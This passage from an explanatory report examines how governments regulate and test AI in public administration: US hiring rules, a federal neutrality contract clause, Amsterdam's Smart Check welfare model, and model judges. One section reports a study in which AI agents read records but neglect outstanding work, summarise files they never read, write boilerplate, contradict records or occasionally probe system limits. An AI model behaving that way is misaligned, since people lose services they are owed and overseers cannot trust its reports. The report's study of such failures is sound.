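In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs federal agencies on the president's behalf, sets the main requirements in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Agencies must apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight by trained staff, and remedies or appeals for the people affected. An agency must pause or stop a high-impact use that does not comply, as the National Law Review explains. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the period ended in April 2026.

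These practices are minimums in the sense used for combining values, because better testing does not excuse an agency from offering appeals. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground lets an agency put its own effectiveness ahead of a safeguard. The agency must justify the waiver and report it publicly.

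All this depends on whether a use counts as high-impact. Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights or access to employment. OMB presumes that some uses, such as screening people for federal jobs, are high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

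In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies how to apply this test. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, names four uses that OPM considers generally not high-impact:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening and summaries
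- checking a file for completeness before a final job offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

According to Kupor, who directs OPM, an official must independently review the underlying record and base the decision on it, not just sign off. If officials in practice merely ratify the AI's output, or their written reasons only restate the AI's, the use is high-impact whatever the procedure on paper. When AI is the only scoring instrument and nobody can review how it reached a score, the use is probably high-impact even if an official certifies the result.

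Two agencies could therefore use the same résumé tool and owe applicants different protections. Suppose each has 300 applications that take ten minutes each to read, or 50 hours in total. At the first agency, an official reads every application with the tool's summary beside it. At the second, an official reads only the summaries, spends one minute on each, and finishes in five hours. Not reading the applications saves the second agency 45 hours, but it also makes the use high-impact, so only that agency has to apply the minimum practices. The first agency can still save some time if the tool points to the right page of a long application, but much less.

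OPM wrote the memo because it considers federal hiring too slow. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average at 87 days, against a target of 80, and describes agencies as overly cautious about the high-impact standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, considers the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he told FedScoop in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact, such as one that helps evaluate applicants.

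An agency that decides a use is not high-impact still has some duties. It must verify, before deployment and periodically afterward, that the tool applies veterans' preference correctly and is accessible to disabled applicants, and it must keep each hiring action auditable. For résumé screening, Kupor also expects enough sampling to support the official's reliance on the output. The duties an exempt agency can skip include the full impact assessment and the monitoring for adverse effects. But an agency has to classify the use before it knows how its officials will behave. Kupor's model wording requires a new determination if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as documented, though an agency that tests little is less likely to find this out.

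Canada avoids much of the problem by defining the scope more broadly. Its rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department can't avoid the questionnaire by describing its system as mere support. The broad scope is tolerable because a low score brings few duties. Under the American test, either all the minimum practices apply to a use or none do, which gives agencies more reason to argue about which uses are covered.

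### Neutrality as a contract term

An agency that buys a language model cannot retrain it, so it has to put some of its requirements in the contract. The United States has tried to do this with political neutrality, turning a contested value into an enforceable duty.

In July 2025 an executive order required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its supporters' best argument is that public money should not pay for a model that distorts facts to suit a political agenda. The order cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

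The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard clause. It changed the duty considerably between March and autumn 2026.

| Version | Supplier's duty | Government's test |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI is truthful and a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas" | Benchmarks that it need not disclose |
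| June draft | Must "ensure" compliance with the principles, with no allowance for effort | Benchmarks that it need not disclose |
| Final clause | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and admit uncertainty | Automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses |

The March wording, as quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* objected that the draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. State laws increasingly require companies to test their models for bias between demographic groups, but the government might treat those tests as ideological. A supplier's duty to treat groups fairly could then conflict with its duty to be neutral.

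The June draft dropped the example but made the duty absolute, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. The law firm adds that, under the draft, contractors had to ensure that other companies' AI complied, although some of those companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics.

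GSA issued the final clause in late September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the clause's duty of accuracy, which is easier to test than neutrality. An assessor can ask a model 500 questions with known answers and count the mistakes, then ask questions on which the evidence is contradictory and count how often its answers mention the contradiction. Tests of neutrality have no known answers. An assessor could ask the model to evaluate claims by politicians of opposing parties and compare the treatment, but if one politician is wrong about the unemployment rate, an accurate model should treat the two claims differently. GSA favoured accuracy by removing most of the neutrality wording.

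The same conflict arises over the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Suppose a tenant asks an office's chatbot why her claim failed. The chatbot explains the income rule and adds that an audit found the office wrongly refused more claims from her district than from others. Officials might disagree about whether the audit finding is a relevant fact or unsolicited ideology.

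Reactions to the final clause were mixed. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers over content they chose to call ideological. Anex-Ries thought an administration could still interpret even the duty of accuracy broadly to advance an agenda, though he saw less room for this than in the drafts.

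The sanctions strengthen McSherry's objection. Under the June draft, the government could suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems. The final clause allows suspension at any time. A supplier can document its reasonable efforts, but this may not help much if officials can suspend the model without first finding a breach. The government needs to be able to stop a harmful system quickly, but it could still give the supplier the reason and the failed test afterwards.

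Other parts of the clause would help an agency to enforce almost any value rule. The supplier must give notice within seven days of a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a supplier can't use its own licence to avoid these duties. A benefits office could use the same structure with a clearer standard, for example by requiring notice of any update that changes the outcome in more than 1 per cent of a fixed set of test cases.

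### Registers and version records

People can't challenge a system they have never heard of. Canada publishes completed impact assessments on its Open Government Portal, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses them to learn how algorithms influence his clients' cases. He might learn little about the software from a single visa refusal, but from the assessment he can find out what the system does and which safeguards the department has promised, then ask whether his client received them.

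During an earlier review of the Canadian directive, some of the people and organisations the government consulted wanted more than publication. They asked for a public register of systems, better assessments that were easier to find, and stronger oversight, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. The government published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025.

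American agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an individual report for every high-impact use. The high-impact label therefore affects how much the public learns about a use as well as which safeguards apply. In Europe, an early proposal for the Omnibus would have ended registration for some systems that perform only preparatory tasks before a person steps in. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies opposed this because it would undermine accountability and public trust. The proposal rested on much the same reasoning as the American hiring memo, that a system matters less when a person acts after it.

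Amsterdam's public register included an entry for the city's welfare-fraud model. How outsiders can use such an entry depends on how detailed it is. If it gives only the system's name and purpose, a journalist can use it to ask for more. To dispute a value rule, people would also need the rule itself, the main thresholds, recent test results and the name of the official who approved them. Publishing all of this can conflict with fraud prevention, so an office may reasonably withhold the exact signals that trigger an investigation while still publishing how often innocent people are investigated.

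A register normally describes the current system, but an appeal may concern a decision made under an earlier version. Suppose an office suspends a tenant in March because her fraud score is 81 and the threshold is 80. In June it raises the threshold to 85, and in October a tribunal hears her case. If the office has kept only the June version, it can't reproduce the March decision, because a score of 81 no longer leads to suspension. It needs a dated copy of the rule, the model and the facts used in the decision.

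Canada's 2024 text required departments to obtain and keep every released version of proprietary software used in these systems, and the proposed revision extended this duty to all software components. Both texts preserved the government's right to test proprietary systems for an audit or a court case, and to let outside experts do so. The revision left out the existing duty to release the government's own custom source code, which had exceptions for secrecy. The public would therefore lose some access, though auditors would keep theirs. Keeping versions is harder when a supplier runs a language model on its own computers and later retires it. The contract then has to guarantee access to the old version for as long as a claimant can appeal, or at least that complete records of its inputs and outputs are kept.

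### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date requires someone to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force if nobody does, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless someone renews it. Canada relies on review dates. Its directive provides for a review of the whole policy every two years, and departments must update their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. GSA's contract clause, in its basic form, has neither safeguard. It remains in force until the agency rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

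An expiry clause like the one for the emergency lung score suits permissions, such as a waiver that lets an agency skip a safeguard. Kupor's model waiver has a stated duration and must be reassessed at least once a year. But an expiry clause is dangerous for a protection. If the 14-day notice rule expired because a committee missed a meeting, the software might start suspending tenants without notice the next morning. A review date is better for protections, and the program should keep applying the old minimum until an authorised official enters a new one.

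### Whether agencies comply

Most of these instruments rely on agencies to describe themselves, so outside audits are valuable. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, assessed nine algorithms against basic requirements in areas such as governance, privacy and data quality, and found that only three met them all. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems in central government and found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register, although the law did not yet require registration.

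In the United States, Anex-Ries observed that several agencies had used the hiring memo's reasoning in their latest inventories, treating tools as outside the high-impact category because they did not make decisions directly. This is not necessarily a breach, since M-25-21 lets agencies rebut the presumption that a tool is high-impact. But an audit of only high-impact systems would not check whether agencies had classified the others correctly. Auditors should therefore sample exempt systems at random too, and watch how staff use them. If officials at one agency spend a minute on each application and agree with the tool 99 times in 100, auditors should examine the agency's written claim that officials review applications independently.

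## Testing whether the check works

Suppose a benefits office reports that 99 per cent of its AI system's decisions passed a check. Either the system rarely breaks the rule, or the check misses most violations. To find out which, the office has to run the check on decisions that someone has already classified, without using it, as following or breaking the rule.

### When breaches are rare

Suppose the system makes 100,000 decisions a year and 1 per cent of them break the rule. The check catches 90 per cent of these breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant decisions.

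| | Breaks the rule | Conforms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Passed | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 alarms, about 15 per cent, are real, and the check wrongly passes another 100 breaches. It gives the right verdict on about 95 per cent of decisions, but a program that passed everything would be right 99 per cent of the time. An office should therefore ask a supplier for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and ignore overall accuracy.

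Reducing one kind of error does little to reduce the other. If the check caught 99 per cent of breaches, false passes would fall from 100 to 10, but five in six alarms would still be false. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of sound decisions, almost half of the alarms would be correct, but 100 breaches would still get through. The first improvement protects claimants whose rights the system has breached, and the second saves staff time and avoids delaying sound decisions, so choosing between them is another value conflict.

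The share of real alarms also depends on how common breaches are. If a supplier tests the same check on files in which half the decisions break the rule, 95 per cent of its alarms will be real. The supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, even though only 15 per cent of the alarms would be real when the office used the check.

The catch rate is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody has a list of the breaches that the check missed. If an auditor reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen passed decisions, she would find about one breach on average, and about one time in three she would find none. Even if she found none, there could still be about 280 missed breaches among the 94,150 passes. To estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points, she would need about 140 known breaches, which means reviewing about 14,000 random decisions.

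Planting breaches takes less work than reviewing files at random. A tester can copy files that follow the rules, change the date of the warning letter in each copy to create a breach, and count how many the check flags. But this tests only the kinds of breach that somebody thought of. A tester who edited the fields of a form would never have created the case of claimant B, whose looming eviction appeared only in the call notes. The office therefore needs some random reviews as well.

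### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias repeatedly, before and during live use. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the code and many of the test results. It had already learned that Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

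The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. An investigation can be stressful even for an applicant who has done nothing wrong, because investigators may demand bank statements, summon her or visit her home. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

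Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is easier to understand than most. People still made the decisions. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checks whether a flagged application deserves investigation, a second investigates and a third decides.

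The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which could carry the biases of the staff who chose and conducted them. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, an unrealistic share given that caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

For its fairness test, the city decided that the number of people the model wrongly flagged, divided by everyone in the group, should be the same for every group. The wrongful-flag rate instead divides that number by the group's innocent applicants, meaning those whose applications did not warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports calculated several metrics for the first version of the model.

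| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last metric, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, a conflict that arises whenever errors are more common in one group than in another. The city rejected that metric because it mainly measures how efficient the predictions are.

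The city's own choice of test also had a weakness. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones were innocent. If a corrected model wrongly flagged exactly 14 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would pass the city's test but flag about 26 per cent of innocent Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of innocent non-Dutch ones.

### From the first test to the pilot

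The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated those it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which gave it a baseline for the model. Agencies rarely do this before they introduce such a system. The table shows which groups the model and the caseworkers each wrongly flagged more often.

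| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested in 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Model after correction | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Pilot, 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more weight to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. After that, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, so by the city's own standards it was ready for real applicants.

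The test did not cover some problems. Full-time parents had been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened the gap, but the city had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

In the 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the register says April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals, whom caseworkers had also wrongly flagged more often. The model also sent more people for investigation than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

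The excess of investigations is fairly easy to explain, because a model trained on cases of which half are suspicious tends to flag too many people in a population where few are. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications are not many for comparing groups. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 146 of 800 women and 120 of 800 men, or 22 per cent more women than men. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in twelve.

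Having caseworkers screen the same applications independently would have helped. If their pattern of errors had shifted too, the applicants had probably changed since 2022. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers did this. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

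Outsiders also had difficulty checking the city's results. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists could audit the model without seeing anyone's file, but they had to trust the officials' figures. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its rerun results differed from the published ones. An agency that wants outsiders to confirm its tests has to keep the test data as carefully as it keeps old versions of the model.

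Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. These claims reflect what the city believed before the pilot, and the entry does not include the pilot's findings.

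### An objection that no fairness metric tested

The people Smart Check would assess had rejected it before any of these results existed. Amsterdam's Participation Council has 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, in response to its comments, used fewer facts about applicants and dropped age. The council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

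The city could not have answered this objection with any fairness metric, because such metrics compare groups with each other. A model that wrongly flagged a fifth of every group would pass the city's test. To test for proportionality, the city would have had to decide how many innocent households it was willing to investigate for each serious error found, and whether the expected savings justified that number. It had most of the figures for this in 2022, before it paid for a pilot. The council might still have rejected any ratio, since it objected to the experiment itself, but the city would then have had to say openly why it was going ahead.

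Officials who worked on the project mostly thought it had ended too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate, but he would have liked about another year to improve it. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that when the city stopped, it went back to caseworkers who were also biased. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, was more doubtful. He thought in hindsight that starting with one of the most complicated systems may have been a mistake, and said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

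De Zwart, by contrast, concluded that the project was "fundamentally a bad idea", even though the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend. He thought the city should have built an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that officials had told the elected council about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. She thought questions such as what kind of profiling is justified were political and could not be settled with a checkbox.

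Berkers makes a strong case that cancelling the model did not make the process fair. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, says the council had always called the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, then postponed it several times. The pilot still worked as a test, because the city stated in advance what the model had to achieve, measured its performance on real applications, and stopped when it fell short.

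### Ready-made tests for agents

Smart Check produced one score per application, which made its errors easy to count. An AI agent may read ten files, write a letter and change a record before anyone reviews its work. Developers usually test agents with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A supplier may offer an agent's benchmark scores as evidence that it is ready for government work.

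Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether benchmarks can support that claim. From seven theories about bureaucracy, automation and related subjects they derived what the paper calls six criteria for a useful test, although its coding table has five:

- The tasks form a process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
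- The tasks occur in the public sector or have to meet the same requirements.
- The results include what the agent costs to run.
- The results include a measure of fairness between groups.

The researchers collected 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and had a language model label them. To test the labelling, they rated 54 papers themselves, two people to each paper, and refined the instructions until the model's answers were close enough to theirs. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9 per cent of the papers reported fairness, 20.7 per cent reported cost, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a whole process relevant to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but none of the eight covered benefits.

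The labelling model was imperfect. Its labels matched the researchers' well on public-sector relevance, cost and fairness, but poorly on whether tasks formed a process. It put 27 per cent of papers in that category, compared with the researchers' 9 per cent. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that such generous labelling makes their negative finding safer. That holds for the process and realism criteria, but the model's labels were stricter than theirs on public-sector relevance, so it could have rejected a paper that qualified. Still, since only one paper reported both cost and fairness, the conclusion would change if at most a few labels were wrong, but those errors would all have to be about the same paper.

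A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a benefits office's agent treats two districts alike. A benchmark can still rule out a poor agent early by revealing a basic weakness, such as an inability to fill in a form correctly.

### Agents that read and do nothing

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built a test closer to office work. They simulated a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each simulation was a folder of records containing work to do, such as a review awaiting a decision, or a shortfall for one group that the agent could find only by comparing two files. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check the agents' work against the records.

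Ten models completed 2,400 runs under four instructions. Three instructions were open-ended, such as "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced anything |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

"Produced anything" is a generous measure because it counts an empty file or a task the agent merely set itself. The second row is arguably more worrying than the first, because half of the agents asked for a summary did not read the records they were summarising.

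The researchers later added 600 runs with an instruction a busy manager might well give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved almost as they had with no task. They named at least one piece of outstanding work in 59 per cent of runs and worked on such a piece in 3 per cent.

A check for forbidden actions would have passed nearly all of these runs. The 14-day rule, for example, applies when an agent proposes to suspend a payment. If the agent reads a tenant's claim, notes that it is complete and never pays it, the rule has no action to test. The tenant gets no money, and the office's records show perfect compliance. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude that, in the near term, omitted work and documents that contradict the records are a greater risk than agents exceeding their authority, which rarely happened in their runs.

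To detect omissions, a check has to run on a schedule. Every night it could list the claims that are more than 30 days old and have neither a decision nor a recorded reason for delay. It should get the claims from the office's intake system, since an agent that overlooked a claim will not have logged it. It also has to test the content of what the agent wrote, because a check that looked only for whether a document exists would accept boilerplate. In more than a third of the open-ended runs where the agent wrote any file, it wrote only boilerplate, such as a file containing "hello world".

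Choosing a model by its errors alone can make omissions more likely. The researchers' university used the test to select an assistant for advising on admissions. It counted contradictions of the records, attempts to probe the system's limits and invalid actions as failures, and also marked models down for boilerplate. It chose Mistral-Small-2603, which had produced anything in only 3.3 per cent of open-ended runs. This may be a sensible choice if staff will always give the assistant an explicit task. An office that wanted an agent to notice neglected claims would need to count inaction as a failure too.

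These percentages are not estimates for the best current agents. The researchers had a limited budget, and most of the models they tested were small or old, including several with only 7 to 12 billion parameters. The agents also could not ask a person questions, although in 32 per cent of open-ended runs they stated that they needed an instruction. The researchers counted these runs as inaction, but a good clerk might also hold off and ask for instructions.

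Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and stronger model, behaved quite differently from the others. It took part only in the additional 600 runs and a small repeat test. It worked on an outstanding problem in 87 per cent of its runs with the manager's instruction, but in 35 per cent it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, for instance by giving a wrong budget figure. More capable agents may therefore work on more of the outstanding problems while also making more errors that the office has to correct. A single model is weak evidence for a trend, but the test costs only about $3 for each model and simulation, so an office can easily repeat it with its own records and a current model.

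### How far model judges agree

Kozachek and Srivastava compared figures with the records partly because their human raters often disagreed about how substantial a file was. For many public values, an office has no such figure to compare, so it has to rely on a human or model judge.

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of other judges or of people. The simple percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when breaches are rare. Suppose two judges each flag 1 per cent of decisions entirely at random. They will agree on 98 per cent of cases, almost always because both said "pass". Statisticians therefore use measures such as kappa:

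kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for these two judges and 1 for perfect agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that, in practice, judges that nearly always answered "safe" had high raw agreement, but this was weak evidence of their reliability.

Model judges agree only moderately on whether a response complies with written values when those values conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to favour one value over another. They asked three model judges whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the company's published specification, a document on how its models should behave. Pairs of judges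 agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42. One judge found fault with 48 per cent of the responses, and the others with about 36 per cent.

The judges mostly disagreed about what the principles meant. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the response because everything in it was true. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because leaving out well-established science made it less accurate. A benefits office could have the same dispute about a refusal letter in which every sentence is correct but the right to appeal is missing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to choose one reading of a contested term to apply it. A verdict of "conforms" alone does not show which reading the judge chose.

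How the judges' votes are combined also affects the result. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time when a majority of judges had to object to a response, and 49.4 per cent of the time when one objection was enough. An office that uses three judges must therefore choose between more false passes and more false alarms.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions of each category reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57, and that models followed the written text more faithfully than human annotators did. Most of the remaining disagreements arose in ambiguous cases where more than one provision applied. So even with better definitions of "prompt" and "accurate", a judge will still lack guidance when a payment cannot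 be both.

### Whether they agree with people

Model judges that agree with each other may still share a mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 model judges, mostly on answers in Indian languages. In the main comparison, five judges and three people rated the same answers. On two subjective standards, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but they agreed with the people only 58 to 66 per cent as much as the people agreed with each other. On a standard with checkable requirements, that figure rose to 88 per cent. Averaging the scores of more judges did not close the gap, because it brought the result closer to what the judges already agreed on.

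Model judges that agree with each other may also all be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and human clinicians rated whether a medical AI had responded properly when it lacked information. The stricter clinician approved 52 per cent of 50 responses, and the model judges' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The sample is small, but an office whose files are often incomplete should check whether its own model judge is too lenient in such cases.

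The study closest to public law, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In these cases, the court asks whether a restriction was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was proportionate. Three senior law students and three language models then compared GPT-5.4's analyses with the court's own. The language models agreed with the students on 96 to 98 per cent of questions about whether a step was present. But their scores for how thorough each step was had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

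Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. The claim of consistency is well supported, since the judges agreed with each other much more than the students did. The claim that they can't replace people is less certain, because the students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and even an excellent judge would have had trouble matching a ranking based on so little variation. For an agency, the contrast between the two tasks still usefully suggests that a model judge can probably tell whether a refusal letter contains a reason, but the agency should not assume that it can tell whether the reason is good.

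Other studies find judges almost as consistent with people as people are with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which used a specific rubric for undesirable behaviour by AI, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and human annotators and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tested whether models kept to an assigned role, and its judge agreed with people on 76.1 per cent of all ratings and 90.7 per cent of those about clear breaches. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) used requests in which values conflict, and its judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.748, compared with 0.760 between people. But that judge only had to identify which values a response expressed, which is easier than deciding whether the response struck an acceptable balance between them.

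The wording of the standard appears to matter at least as much as the choice of model. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested one judge on two British rules about advertisements for cryptoassets. The judge was right 96 per cent of the time about whether an advertisement was "fair, clear and not misleading", but only 74 per cent of the time about whether it would "deliver good outcomes" for customers. Agreement with a second judge, measured by kappa, fell from 0.85 to 0.49. The exact figures are uncertain because Sarkar alone decided the correct answers and there were only about 40 advertisements per rule. Lower accuracy on the second rule is to be expected, since a judge has to predict outcomes but can find a misleading sentence in the text.

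An office that adopts a model judge should therefore measure its two error rates on the office's own cases, by comparing its verdicts with those of people who have not seen them. It should report ordinary cases separately from those in which values conflict, since many easy cases can hide poor results on the hard ones. It also has to repeat the test whenever someone edits the standard, even if the edit is only stylistic. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges changed 6 to 9 per cent of their verdicts when researchers moved an exception to another place in a policy without altering the policy's meaning. On 100,000 decisions, 6 per cent would be 6,000 changed verdicts, six times the number of real breaches in the example at the start of this section.

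## Sending cases to human reviewers

When a check flags a decision or returns "undetermined", the office usually sends the case to an official. Many governments treat this step as the main safeguard against a faulty system. How well it works depends on which cases reach the official, what information comes with them, and whether she has the time and authority to overrule the system.

### When to escalate

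A benefits office has at least five reasons to escalate a case. The table gives a signal that software could use for each reason, and something that signal would miss.

| Reason | Example | Signal | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules conflict | One rule requires a decision within ten days, another a hearing first | The rules give opposite results | A conflict with a rule that nobody has encoded |
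| A fact is missing | The file has no date for the warning letter | An empty field | A fact that staff recorded in the wrong place |
| The standard is vague | Staff must recover debts "proportionately" | A tag on the rule, or disagreement between model judges | A wrong reading that all the judges share |
| The case is new | An employer pays a claimant partly in free rent | Few similar past cases | Unusual circumstances behind an ordinary form |
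| The effect is severe and hard to undo | Stopping someone's rent money | A list of actions that always need approval | Harm from inaction, such as never paying a valid claim |

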